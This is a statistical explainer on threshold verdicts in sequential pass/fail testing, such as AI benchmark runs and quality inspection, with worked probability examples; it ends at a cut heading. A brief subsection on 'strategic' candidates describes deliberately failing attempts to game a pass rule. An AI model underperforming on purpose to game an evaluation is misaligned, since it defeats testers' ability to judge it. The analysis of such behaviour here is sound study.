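# Threshold verdicts in sequential pass/fail testing

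## What is a threshold verdict, and what does "losing nothing" mean?

A threshold verdict passes a candidate who succeeds in enough of a series of attempts. It doesn't matter which attempts succeeded, or whether the successes came early or late. Quality inspectors judge batches of goods this way, and AI developers use the same method to judge models. Since the method throws information away, when can a tester keep only the count and still decide as well as any rule could? Statisticians studied this question in the 1950s for candidates who always try their best, and economists have since studied it for candidates who can fail on purpose.

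### Histories, counts and rules

Suppose an AI system attempts a task three times, each time from a fresh start, and the tester must then pass or fail it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *CUA-SWE* on a benchmark of software repairs, giving each of three frontier models (GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5) three runs at every task.

An *attempt* is one such run, and it ends in success (S) or failure (F). Three attempts can turn out in eight ways: SSS, SSF, SFS, FSS, SFF, FSF, FFS and FFF. Each of these ordered records is a *history*. If the tester sets different tasks, the history also records which task each attempt used. The *count* is the number of successes in a history, so SSF, SFS and FSS all have a count of two. The *verdict* is the tester's decision after a complete history, written as a probability of passing, where 1 is a sure pass, 0 is a sure fail,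 and a value in between means the tester decides by a random draw.

Under a *count rule*, the verdict depends only on the number of attempts and the number of successes. A *threshold verdict* is a count rule under which the tester passes every candidate above some fixed count, fails every candidate below it, and may use a random draw for candidates exactly at that count.

Restricting the verdict to a threshold greatly reduces the number of possible rules. Without random draws, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign a pass or a fail to the eight histories of three attempts. Only 2⁴ = 16 of them use the number of successes alone, since there are four possible counts, and only five are thresholds: always pass, pass on at least one success, pass on at least two, pass on all three, or never pass. With ten attempts, there are 1,024 histories and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits, but only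 2,048 count rules and 12 thresholds. A tester who knows that some threshold is good enough can compare all twelve by hand.

Benchmark designers mostly report two of the possible thresholds, the lowest nontrivial one (at least one success) and the highest (success on every attempt). In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times on each task in a suite of office and dialogue work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 82.4% of the tasks and all three times on 70.4%. For GPT 5.4, the same two thresholds gave 78.4% and 60.3%. Each model's two figures come from the same runs. The choice of threshold can even reverse a ranking. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks with eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, the Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and the Opus model on 17. When all eight attempts had to succeed, Opus passed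 six tasks and Gemini passed none.

The economic theory relies on a related property, which Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, call the *cutoff property*. A rule has this property if, for some number k\*, it passes every history with more than k\* successes and fails every history with fewer. Either verdict is allowed for each history with exactly k\* successes. For three attempts, the rule "pass if the last two attempts both succeed" passes SSS and FSS and fails the other six histories. It has the cutoff property with k\* = 2, but it is not a threshold verdict, because it passes FSS and fails SSF, which has the same number of successes. Of the 256 deterministic rules for three attempts, 17 have the cutoff property.

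### What the tester wants

The candidate has a fixed ability, its *type*, which is its chance of success on each task when it tries. The tester classifies the possible types as good ones, which should pass, and bad ones, which should fail, but cannot see the candidate's type. For example, there might be two types, a good one that succeeds on 80% of attempts and a bad one that succeeds on 40%.

The tester can make two errors: failing a good candidate or passing a bad one. Under the rule "pass on at least two successes out of three", the good candidate passes with probability 0.896, so the tester wrongly fails it about 10% of the time. The bad candidate passes with probability 0.352. Statisticians treat "the candidate is bad" as the hypothesis that the test may reject, so in the terms used in *Topics in the Design of Experiments* (Coad, 2020), 0.352 is the test's significance level and 0.896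 is its power.

Before the first attempt, the tester has a *prior belief*, say a 50% chance that the candidate is good. The tester updates this belief using the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the history is if the candidate is good than if it is bad. The history SSF has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for the good type and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 for the bad one, a ratio of 4/3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the test, so even odds become 4 to 3, or a 57% chance that the candidate is good.

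| Count | Histories | Probability of each, good type (0.8) | Probability of each, bad type (0.4) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | SSS | 0.512 | 0.064 | 8 |
| 2 | SSF, SFS, FSS | 0.128 | 0.096 | 4/3 |
| 1 | SFF, FSF, FFS | 0.032 | 0.144 | 2/9 |
| 0 | FFF | 0.008 | 0.216 | 1/27 |

There are eight histories but only four likelihood ratios, one for each count. This is what it means for the count to be a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything the data can tell about the unknown ability. Once the tester knows that there were two successes, the chance that the failure came last is one third for the good type and one third for the bad type, so the position of the failure carries no news. (This relies on the three attempts being alike and independent.)

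Deb and Stewart put the tester's aim into a payoff: 1 for passing a good type, −1 for passing a bad one, 0 for failing anybody. The expected payoff is then a weighted sum of pass rates. Write πᵢ for the prior probability of type i and vᵢ for its chance of passing. The tester wants to maximise

Σ πᵢvᵢ over the good types − Σ πᵢvᵢ over the bad types.

With even odds, the two-out-of-three threshold earns 0.5 × 0.896 − 0.5 × 0.352 = 0.272. Deb and Stewart show that unequal stakes are equivalent to a different prior, so assuming equal stakes is less restrictive than it looks. If passing a bad candidate loses three times as much as passing a good one gains, a tester with even odds should act as though the chance of a good candidate were 25%.

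### Two senses of losing nothing

In the weak sense, a tester loses nothing by using a threshold if, *for a given prior*, the best threshold verdict earns as much as the best rule of any kind.

The tester can find the best rule of any kind without searching through all 256 (or 2¹⁰²⁴). The payoff is a sum over histories, so the tester can settle each history separately and pass the candidate whenever the odds after that history favour a good type. For the same reason, a random draw never raises the payoff here. With even prior odds, the likelihood ratios in the table imply passing SSS, SSF, SFS and FSS and failing the rest. This is the threshold rule at two, and its payoff of 0.272 is the highest any rule can achieve.

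| Successes needed to pass | Good type passes | Bad type passes | Payoff, 30% prior chance of good | Payoff, 50% | Payoff, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always pass) | 1 | 1 | −0.400 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.784 | −0.251 | 0.104 | **0.814** |
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.022 | **0.272** | 0.771 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.064 | **0.109** | 0.224 | 0.454 |
| 4 (never pass) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best threshold depends on the prior. A pessimist requires three successes, while an optimist requires only one. A regulator and a developer who disagree about the prior will therefore disagree about the threshold, and they can't tell from the weak sense alone whether a threshold is the right kind of rule.

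The strong sense does not involve a prior. It means that *for every rule* there is a threshold verdict that passes each good type at least as often and each bad type no more often. No term in the payoff then gets worse, whatever weights the tester attaches, so the strong sense implies the weak one.

Under the rule "pass if the first attempt succeeds", a good candidate with ability 0.8 passes 80% of the time and a bad one with ability 0.4 passes 40% of the time. Requiring at least two successes in three attempts changes these rates to 89.6% and 35.2%, which is better for the tester whatever the prior. But if there is a second bad type, with ability 0.6, its pass rate rises from 60% to 64.8%, so the new rule is no longer an improvement for every type. The tester can restore the improvement by randomizing, always passing candidates with three successes and passing those with two with probability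 3/4. The good type then loses nothing, since it still passes 80% of the time, while the pass rates of the two bad types fall from 60% to 54% and from 40% to 28%.

In general, a threshold verdict needs the random draw to lose nothing in the strong sense. The rule that asks for success on the last two attempts passes the good type with probability 0.64 and the bad type, whose success rate is 0.4, with probability 0.16. If the threshold is two successes out of three, the bad type passes too often (0.352), and if it is three, the good type passes too rarely (0.512). A threshold verdict that always passes three successes and passes two with probability 1/3 matches both of the original rule's probabilities exactly.

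With one good and one bad type, the strong sense holds by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis tests. In Coad's version, no test at a given significance level has more power than the one based on the likelihood ratio. When attempts are alike, that test is a threshold on the count. For many types, the classic reference is Karlin and Rubin's *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (1956). It shows that monotone rules, which in a pass/fail decision are the threshold verdicts, form an "essentially complete" class, meaning that for any procedure some monotone one does at least as well whatever the true ability. Its examples include the binomial distribution, which governs the number of successes in a fixed number of like attempts. Under a strict version of the monotone likelihood ratio condition, and for a broad class of losses, Brown,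 Cohen and Strawderman's *A Complete Class Theorem* (1976) constructs a strictly better monotone procedure for any non-monotone one.

The weak sense can hold when the strong sense fails. Suppose the three attempts are three different tasks, on which the good type succeeds with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the bad type with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The count then has the same distribution for both types, so no count rule can distinguish them. A tester who starts out 95% sure that the candidate is good should pass everybody, since even the least favourable history leaves the odds slightly in favour of a good type. "Always pass" is a threshold verdict, so at that prior the tester loses nothing in the weak sense. The strong sense fails badly, because the rule "pass if the third attempt succeeds" passes 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, and no threshold verdict comes close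 to those rates. With even odds this rule earns 0.3 and the best threshold earns zero.

### The count is enough, and the verdict rises with it

A threshold verdict rests on two claims. The first is that the count is enough to decide the verdict, so histories with equal counts can share one. The second is that the verdict rises with the count from certain failure to certain success, with at most one count in between where neither is certain. Karlin and Rubin's opening assumption has two corresponding parts: a single sufficient statistic summarises the observations, and the likelihood ratio is a monotone function of that statistic.

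For the two invented types, the likelihood ratio after k successes in three attempts is 6ᵏ/27. It depends on the results only through k, which is the first claim, and each further success multiplies it by six, which gives the second. The general formula in Stanford's *STATS 300A Lecture 13* (2015) has the same form. For a large family of distributions, the ratio depends on the data only through a sum, and the most powerful test of a lower parameter value against a higher one rejects the lower value when the sum is large.

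Neither claim implies the other. For example, a school might want pupils of middling ability for a middle set. The good type answers correctly half the time, and the two bad types do so 10% and 90% of the time. If half of all pupils are the good type and a quarter belong to each bad type, the best verdict after three questions is to admit pupils with one or two right answers and reject those with none or three. The order of the answers is still irrelevant, but an extra right answer can count against a pupil. Conversely, when some tasks are harder than others, the tester may need to know *which* tasks a candidate solved, even if an extra success never counts against the candidate.

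Ignoring the second claim can make a tester much more likely to pass a bad candidate. Suppose a tester finds three successes out of three suspicious and passes only candidates with exactly two. Under this count rule, the good candidate (0.8) passes with probability 0.384 and the bad one (0.4) with probability 0.288. If the tester instead fails every candidate with fewer than three successes and passes those with three with probability 3/4, the good candidate still passes with probability 0.384, but the bad one passes with probability 0.048.

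### Passive and strategic candidates

These pass rates are for a *passive* candidate, which makes full effort on every attempt. A *strategic* candidate knows the rule and will deliberately fail an attempt if that improves its chance of passing the test. Deb and Stewart use the passive candidate as their benchmark and then ask what changes when the candidate is strategic.

Under the exactly-two rule, a strategic candidate that succeeds on the first two attempts deliberately fails the third, and so passes whenever it could have managed two or more successes. This raises the good type's pass rate from 0.384 to 0.896 and the bad type's from 0.288 to 0.352, the same rates as under two out of three. When attempts are all alike, a candidate facing a threshold gains nothing by failing, since one more success never lowers the verdict. So when candidates are strategic, the vᵢ in the tester's payoff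 are pass rates under each type's best play, and a claim that thresholds lose nothing has to hold against every other rule after the candidates have adapted to it.

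## Why can the order of results be ignored when all attempts are alike?

Take a passive candidate who makes n attempts, a number fixed in advance, and who succeeds on each with the same probability p whatever happened on the others. The probability of a history is then a product of n factors: p for each success and 1 − p for each failure. Rearranging the factors doesn't change the product, so every history with k successes has probability

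pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

As with the three attempts in the earlier table, histories with the same number of passes and the same number of failures therefore have equal likelihood ratios, so they lead to the same posterior belief whatever the prior.

### Throwing the order away

Lehmann (1959), in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, gives a more concrete argument. Given k successes, every arrangement of them is equally likely, whatever p is. A tester who kept only the count could therefore make up a new record by placing the successes at random. For every ability, the made-up record has the same distribution as the real one, so any rule passes each type equally often on either record.

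For example, suppose a candidate makes ten attempts and the rule is "pass if the last five attempts all succeed", which a candidate of ability p satisfies with probability p⁵. If there were nine successes, the one failure fell in the first half with probability 1/2, so a tester who has only the count can pass the candidate with probability 1/2. The corresponding probability is 2/9 for eight successes and 1/12 for seven. This count rule passes candidates of every ability exactly as often as the original rule, so the tester loses nothing by ignoring the order. A threshold rule is better than either, as shown below.

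The total number of successes is what Lehmann calls *minimal* sufficient, which means any coarser summary loses information about p. Recording the successes in the first five attempts and in the last five separately would also be sufficient, but it would keep unnecessary detail.

### Why the verdict rises with the count

A threshold also requires a higher count to favour higher ability. To check this, compare a higher ability q with a lower ability p. Replacing one failure by a success multiplies the likelihood ratio of q to p by

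q(1 − p) / p(1 − q),

which is greater than 1 whenever q is greater than p. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property for a fixed number of like attempts.

Suppose the good type succeeds on 90% of attempts, the bad type on 70%, and the tester starts with even odds. For a fixed number of attempts, each success in place of a failure multiplies the odds that the type is good by 27/7, or about 3.86.

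| Successes out of 10 | Number of histories | Likelihood ratio, good to bad | Chance that the candidate is good | Probability of this count, good type | Probability of this count, bad type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12.3 | 92.5% | 0.349 | 0.028 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.20 | 76.2% | 0.387 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.83 | 45.3% | 0.194 | 0.233 |
| 7 | 120 | 0.22 | 17.7% | 0.057 | 0.267 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.06 | 5.3% | 0.011 | 0.200 |
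| 5 or fewer | 638 | at most 0.014 | at most 1.4% | 0.002 | 0.150 |

The ratio favours the good type at nine or more successes, so the best rule is "at least 9". It passes the good type with probability 0.736 and the bad type with probability 0.149, for an expected payoff of 0.293. The expected payoff would be 0.274 if the rule required only eight successes and 0.160 if it required all ten.

Eight successes count slightly against the candidate, even though 80% is exactly halfway between the two abilities, because failures are more informative than successes here. A success multiplies the odds by only 9/7, since both types usually succeed, while a failure divides them by 3. It therefore takes more than four successes to make up for one failure.

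"At least 9" is the best rule when the prior chance that a candidate is good is between about 24% and 55%. Outside that range, the best rule is still a threshold, but at a different count.

This also works with several good and bad types, as long as every good type has higher ability than every bad one. Replacing a failure with a success multiplies a history's probability by p/(1 − p) for a candidate of ability p. This multiplies the total weight on the good types by an average of their p/(1 − p) values, and the total weight on the bad types by an average of theirs. Every good type's value exceeds every bad type's, so the odds that the candidate is good rise each time a success replaces a failure.

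### Two abilities and a limit on one error

Testers who would rather not commit to a prior can instead limit how often a bad candidate passes, then look for the rule that passes the good candidate most often within that limit. Neyman and Pearson (1933) solved this problem for two fully specified hypotheses in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They left the balance between the two errors to the investigator and compared it to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner.

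In these terms, the Neyman-Pearson lemma states that among all rules that pass the bad type with probability at most α, the one that passes the good type most often passes the histories with the highest likelihood ratios. Lehmann compares the tester to a shopper on a budget, who buys the items that give the most value for their price. A history's value is its probability under the good type, its price is its probability under the bad type, and the budget is α, so value for price is the likelihood ratio. In the ten-attempt example, the tester would choose the all-success history first, then the ten histories with nine successes.

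To prove the lemma, let c be the likelihood ratio at which the budget runs out. Write G(h) and B(h) for the probabilities of history h under the good and bad types, φ(h) for the verdict under the likelihood-ratio rule, and φ\*(h) for the verdict under any rival that stays within the budget. Then

Σ [φ(h) − φ\*(h)] × [G(h) − cB(h)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all histories. If a history's ratio is above c, then φ(h) = 1 and neither bracket is negative. If the ratio is below c, then φ(h) = 0 and neither bracket is positive. At exactly c, the second bracket is zero. Rearranging the sum shows that φ's advantage in passing good candidates is at least c times the difference between the two rules' pass rates for bad ones. That difference can't be negative, because φ spends the whole budget and φ\* spends no more than that.

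Lehmann also shows that every best rule agrees with φ except on histories whose ratio is exactly c. On those histories, the tester can choose any verdicts that use up the budget, including a single probability for all of them. In the pass/fail setting, these are the histories with exactly the threshold count, so the verdict at that count may depend on order but never has to. Deb and Stewart's cutoff property allows the same freedom.

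### When the tester needs a random draw

Neyman and Pearson worked out their theory for continuous data, where a tester can usually spend the budget exactly. Counts are lumpier. Suppose the tester wants to pass bad candidates exactly 5% of the time. Requiring ten successes passes them 2.8% of the time and requiring nine passes them 14.9% of the time, with nothing in between. The tester can reach 5% by always passing ten successes and passing nine with probability

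(0.0500 − 0.0282) / 0.1211 ≈ 0.18.

The good type's pass rate then rises from 34.9% to 41.8%.

A tester who refuses to draw lots could use the order of results instead, for example by passing nine successes only if the failure came on the last attempt. This rule passes the bad type 4.0% of the time and the good type 38.7% of the time, which beats the strict ten-success threshold within the same limit. The order helps only because the position of the failure acts as a ten-sided die, and a real die would work just as well. Lehmann notes that, in practice, testers often prefer to change the target error rate to avoid randomising.

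A tester who maximises expected payoff still does not need a draw. With the two types above, the two verdicts have equal expected payoffs at nine successes only if the prior chance of a good candidate is about 23.8%, and then the tester can choose either.

Randomising can help a tester who has no prior and wants to protect against the worst case. In an example of Lehmann's, a tester must decide after one toss whether a coin is ordinary or has two heads. Tails proves that it is ordinary. If the tester always answers "two heads" after heads, the error rate is 1/2 for an ordinary coin, and if the tester always answers "ordinary", it is 1 for a two-headed coin. Answering "ordinary" with probability 1/3 after heads lowers the worst-case error rate to 1/3, which is the rate for either coin.

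### Abilities above and below a line

Real candidates' abilities span more than two levels. Suppose the tester wants to pass everyone above some ability p₀ and fail everyone at or below it. The tester still needs only thresholds on the count, by the Karlin–Rubin theorem. Lehmann's textbook proof builds on the two-ability lemma.

The first step is to compare a candidate exactly at the line with one at some higher ability p₁. The best test is a threshold, which the tester sets using only the pass rate at p₀. Because the threshold doesn't depend on p₁, it is best against every ability above the line. UW-Madison's *Stat 710, Lecture 14* (2019) identifies this as the step that extends a test of one alternative to a range of them.

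Second, a threshold's pass rate rises with ability, so candidates below the line pass less often than one at the line, and the limit on errors holds for them too. Third, the lemma also applies in reverse, so among rules with a given pass rate at p₀, the threshold gives every candidate below the line the lowest possible pass rate.

Any rule can be compared with the threshold that has the same pass rate at the line. Under that threshold, everyone above the line passes at least as often as under the original rule, and everyone below it passes no more often. Switching to the threshold therefore makes the verdict no less accurate for anyone.

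The five-in-a-row rule shows the size of the gain. With the line at 0.8, the matching threshold always passes ten successes and passes nine with probability 0.82.

| Candidate's ability | Passes if the last five attempts must succeed | Passes under the matching threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| 0.70 | 0.168 | 0.128 |
| 0.80 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.667 |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.857 |

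The theorem makes few assumptions about how serious each mistake is. Mistakes can be more serious the further a candidate is from the required ability, provided that passing is the better decision above that level and failing is the better one below it. Quah and Strulovici later extended the result to a wider class of payoffs. The theorem doesn't determine the threshold. Lehmann shows that each threshold is better than any other for some abilities and worse for others, so the tester still has to decide which error matters more.

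### When the best count is in the middle

Everything so far depends on good and bad candidates lying on opposite sides of a line. This condition fails for the school that wanted pupils of middling ability, and for someone looking for a fair coin among biased ones. Neyman and Pearson met the same difficulty when they tested whether the mean of a normal distribution had a given value. The best test against a higher mean rejects that value when the sample average is large, and the best test against a lower mean rejects it when the average is small, so no single test is best against both.

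Suppose half the coins are fair, a quarter land heads 80% of the time, and a quarter land heads 20% of the time. The tester tosses one coin ten times. The order of results still doesn't matter, because the tosses are alike, but the likelihood ratio of fair to biased rises and then falls as the number of heads grows. It is 9.3 at five heads, 1.16 at three or seven, and 0.29 at two or eight. The best rule passes coins with three to seven heads. It passes 89% of fair coins and 32% of biased ones, which gives a payoff of 0.284.

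The best threshold is "at least three heads". It excludes most coins biased towards tails but passes nearly all those biased towards heads. Its payoff is 0.142, exactly half that of the best rule, because the two kinds of bias are symmetric and a threshold can screen out only one.

### Exchangeable attempts

The tester can ignore the order if all orderings of the same results are equally probable. This property is called *exchangeability*, and it is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose a candidate is rested on half of all test days and tired on the rest, and succeeds 90% of the time when rested and 50% when tired. Attempts on the same day are not independent, because an early success makes it more likely that the candidate is rested, which raises the chance of another success from 70% to about 76%. But SSF, SFS and FSS are still equally likely.

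Exchangeability has to hold for each type separately. If good candidates always produced SF and bad ones always produced FS, a tester who considered the two types equally likely would expect both orders equally often, but the order would reveal the candidate's type. When exchangeability holds for each type, the probability of a history is the probability of its count divided by the number of histories with that count. That number is the same for every type, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio.

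Bruno de Finetti's theorem, which *de Finetti Style Theorems With Applications to Network Analysis* (2021) dates to 1931, connects this condition to a fixed ability. If a pass/fail sequence could go on forever and all its orderings are equally probable, it is a mixture of sequences of independent attempts. In effect, p is drawn once from a distribution, and every attempt then succeeds with that probability. A tester who believes only that order is irrelevant, however long the test, is therefore committed to a prior over p. Beliefs about the number of successes can determine that prior. If every count from 0 to n seems equally likely, for every n, the prior must be uniform. Banerjee and Richardson showed that the chance of n successes in n attempts, specified for every n, is enough to determine the prior.

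The theorem can fail for finite sequences, as Kerns (2006) examined in detail. An inspector who draws both items from a box containing one sound item and one defective will see SF or FS with equal probability, and never SS or FF. No mixture of independent attempts can produce this, because any value of p gives some chance of two like results. But the order is still of no use to the inspector, and thresholds may still work. Lehmann shows that when an inspector samples from a larger lot without replacement, the number of defective items in the sample still has a monotone likelihood ratio, so the best test of whether the lot has too many defects is a threshold on that number.

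Exchangeability doesn't guarantee that the best rule is a threshold. Suppose a steady candidate always succeeds 70% of the time, while an erratic one succeeds 95% of the time on half of all test days and 30% on the others. The steady candidate is better on average (70% against 62.5%), and the tester wants to pass it and fail the erratic one. The erratic candidate is over ten times as likely to succeed in all ten of ten attempts. If the two candidates are equally likely before testing, the tester should pass anyone with five to eight successes and fail anyone with nine or ten.

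## Does the count still suffice when the tester can stop early?

The rule "at least 9 of 10", which best separated a 90% candidate from a 70% one, often settles the verdict before the tenth attempt. A candidate with two failures can no longer reach nine successes, and one with nine successes has already passed. The tester can stop at either point and still give every candidate the same verdict as all ten attempts would. Statisticians call this *curtailment*. The pass rates stay at 0.736 for the 90% candidate and 0.149 for the 70% one, while the average length of the test falls from ten attempts to 8.76 and 6.03, respectively. Coad describes a one-sided version, in which an inspector stops as soon as a sample contains too many defective items. Whatever the true defect rate, the inspector rejects the batch exactly as often as with the full sample.

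Curtailment distorts the recorded success rate. A candidate with a true success rate of 70% averages a recorded rate of about 60% on the shortened test, because most of its tests stop on a failure. Coad warns that estimates that are unbiased at a fixed length generally become biased when the results decide the length.

### Attempts and successes

Curtailment skips only the attempts that can't change the verdict. If attempts are expensive, the tester may want to stop sooner. A candidate that succeeds in its first eight attempts will fail the full test only if it fails both remaining attempts, which happens to 1% of good candidates and 9% of bad ones, so the tester may prefer to pass it straight away.

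The tester now needs a *stopping rule*, which determines after each attempt whether to continue, and a verdict for each point at which the test can stop. The number of successes, k, is no longer enough for either, so the tester must also know the number of attempts, n. For example, eight successes in eight attempts favour the 90% candidate over the 70% one by about 7.5 to 1, while eight in ten slightly favour the 70% candidate.

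Given those two numbers, the order of the results still doesn't affect the verdict. The decision to stop depends only on results already in the history, so it adds no information about p, and the likelihood ratio is the same as in a fixed-length test.

The error rates do depend on the stopping rule. Suppose a tester with even prior odds checks after every attempt and passes the candidate as soon as the good type is more likely than the bad. A single success is enough, so 70% of bad candidates pass on their first attempt. In Coad's similar example with normal data, a tester who checks repeatedly needs a stricter limit than the usual 1.96 standard errors to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%.

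### When a summary is enough for stopping

It is less obvious that the tester can also ignore the order of results when deciding whether to continue. Bahadur (1954), in *Sufficiency and statistical decision functions*, extended the case for sufficient statistics from fixed-length experiments to sequential ones, which require a second condition. *A Note on Bahadur's Transitivity* (Greenshtein, 1993) summarises the result: in some sequential problems, the tester loses nothing by keeping only a sequence of summaries that are both sufficient and *transitive*. A summary is transitive if, for a candidate of any given ability, it keeps all the information in the record that helps predict the next summary.

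A sufficient summary can leave out a result that the tester needs when deciding whether to stop, as an invented test shows. Every candidate has a 50% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. Those who succeed get a second task on which good candidates succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. Those who fail get one on which everyone succeeds half the time. The first result carries no information about ability, so a tester could discard it and still have a sufficient summary. But it does show whether the second attempt is worth making. If that attempt costs 0.1, good and bad candidates are equally likely, and the payoffs are the same as before, a tester who remembers the first result continues only after a success and earns 0.15. A tester who has forgotten it can do no better than always continuing, which earns 0.10.

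When attempts are alike and independent, the count is transitive as well as sufficient, because the next attempt succeeds with probability p whatever the record. Exchangeability for each type is also enough. The chance that a success follows a given history is the probability of the history with that success added, divided by the probability of the original history, and under exchangeability both probabilities depend only on the histories' counts.

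Any stopping rule that uses the order of results then has an equivalent that uses only the count. Take the rule "stop as soon as two results in a row agree, and pass the candidate if they are successes". Under this rule, a candidate can reach two successes in three attempts through FSS or SFS. The tester stops and passes the candidate after FSS but continues after SFS. Both histories have probability p²(1 − p), so a tester who sees only "two out of three" can stop and pass the candidate with probability 1/2. Choosing the probabilities this way at every point gives a test with the same pass rate and the same distribution of lengths for candidates of every ability. *A Characterization of Sufficiency* (Bahadur, 1955) also showed that, under certain structural conditions, rules based on a summary can match or beat all others only if the summary is sufficient.

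### Working backwards from the last attempt

The best stopping rule depends on what attempts cost. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, set up the general problem, in which a decision-maker chooses at each stage whether to stop and act or pay for more information. If the number of attempts is limited, the tester can find this rule by *backward induction*, which means finding the best decision after the last possible attempt and then working back to the start.

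Suppose the good type succeeds on 80% of attempts and the bad type on 40%, and the candidate is equally likely to be either before testing. The tester can make up to three attempts, each of which reduces the payoff by 0.05. In the table below, "payoff from stopping" is the payoff from passing or failing the candidate immediately, whichever is higher, and "payoff from going on" assumes that the tester chooses optimally afterwards. Neither includes the deductions for attempts already made.

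| Attempts | Successes | Chance that the candidate is good | Payoff from stopping | Payoff from going on | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 88.9% | 0.778 | – | pass |
| 3 | 2 | 57.1% | 0.143 | – | pass |
| 3 | 1 | 18.2% | 0 | – | fail |
| 3 | 0 | 3.6% | 0 | – | fail |
| 2 | 2 | 80.0% | 0.600 | 0.550 | pass |
| 2 | 1 | 40.0% | 0 | 0.030 | go on |
| 2 | 0 | 10.0% | 0 | −0.050 | fail |
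| 1 | 1 | 66.7% | 0.333 | 0.360 | go on |
| 1 | 0 | 25.0% | 0 | −0.035 | fail |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.166 | go on |

After three attempts, the tester can only pass or fail the candidate, so those four rows follow from the odds. After two attempts with one success, stopping means failing the candidate, for a payoff of zero. A third attempt would succeed with probability 0.56, and success would lead to a position worth 0.143. The attempt is therefore worth 0.08 on average, or 0.03 after subtracting the 0.05 for making it, so the tester should go on. After two successes, a third attempt can't change the verdict, so the tester should stop and save the 0.05. The tester then repeats the calculation for one attempt, using the values found for two.

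The best rule earns 0.166. Always making three attempts would earn 0.122, and curtailing the two-out-of-three rule would earn 0.152.

This rule treats some candidates with the same number of successes differently. A candidate that would produce SFS gets a third attempt and passes, while one that would produce FSS fails after its first attempt. Under curtailment, both would pass. But the tester never uses the order of the results, because the rule depends only on the numbers of attempts and successes so far. An early failure is worse for the candidate because the tester stops before seeing the successes that would have followed.

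### Why the decisions follow the count

In the table, a higher count at a given number of attempts always moves the decision from failing towards passing. With two types of candidate, good and bad, this happens for any costs and any maximum length. Let g be the chance that the candidate is good. If a plan for the remaining attempts earns x on average with a good candidate and y with a bad one, its expected payoff is gx + (1 − g)y, which is a straight line in g. The payoff from continuing with the best plan is the highest of these lines at each g, so it is convex in g.

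When g is zero, going on is worse than failing the candidate, because it uses an attempt and gains nothing. If going on is no better than failing at some higher g, convexity implies that it is no better at any lower g. The tester therefore fails the candidate whenever g is below some limit. The same argument, starting from g = 1 and comparing going on with passing, gives a second limit above which the tester passes the candidate. If there is a gap between the limits, the tester goes on when g is inside it. For a fixed number of attempts, g rises with every extra success, so the limits on g give limits on the count.

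With many possible abilities, a single number no longer describes the tester's belief, so this proof doesn't carry over directly. Sobel (1953), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Decision Functions for Certain Standard Sequential Problems*, solved the problem for a tester who wants to know whether ability is above or below a line. Sobel's rules set an interval of success counts for each number of attempts. The tester continues while the count is inside the interval, passes the candidate if it is above, and fails the candidate if it is below. At an endpoint the tester may stop, continue or choose at random. The curtailed "at least 9 of 10" rule has this form, because after n attempts the tester continues only if the candidate has n − 1 or n successes and fewer than nine.

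Thresholds form an essentially complete class in fixed-length tests, and Sobel showed that these interval rules form one among sequential rules with bounded risk. A rule's *risk* at a given ability is its expected loss there, which in a sequential test includes losses from making attempts as well as from wrong verdicts. A tester who keeps to Sobel's rules therefore loses nothing in the strong sense, even when attempts count toward the loss. Sobel's theorem assumes independent observations from one of a family of distributions that includes the binomial, normal, Poisson and exponential. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, had already applied the notion of an essentially complete class to *Bayes rules*, the rules that are best for some prior.

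Brown, Cohen and Strawderman (1979), in *Monotonicity of Bayes Sequential Tests*, extended Sobel's results for a risk that is a weighted sum of the chance of a wrong verdict and the expected cost of testing. They gave conditions under which every Bayes rule is *monotone*, meaning that after any given number of attempts, the tester fails low counts, continues at middling ones and passes high ones. Pass/fail attempts meet these conditions, so a tester with a prior need only consider monotone rules. The same is true without a prior, because the monotone rules are essentially complete.

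An essentially complete class can leave out rules that are just as good as those inside it, such as the order-based rule with the two matching results, which has an exact equivalent. A *complete* class leaves out a rule only if some member has no greater risk at any ability and a lower risk at one or more. Brown, Cohen and Strawderman (1980) proved in *Complete Classes for Sequential Tests of Hypotheses* that the Bayes rules form a complete class if the first attempt has a positive cost and the set of bad abilities, together with its boundary, is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Berk, Brown and Cohen showed in *Properties of Bayes Sequential Tests* that risk changes continuously with ability, and used this to obtain further complete-class results for tests whose cost is the expected number of observations.

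These theorems apply when good and bad abilities lie on opposite sides of a threshold. The results are less tidy when the tester asks whether a parameter equals a particular value, such as whether a coin is fair. In *Two-Sided Sequential Tests*, Brown and Greenshtein (1992) described a monotonicity property of Bayes rules for some families of distributions but found a counterexample for the normal distribution.

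### Wald's sequential test

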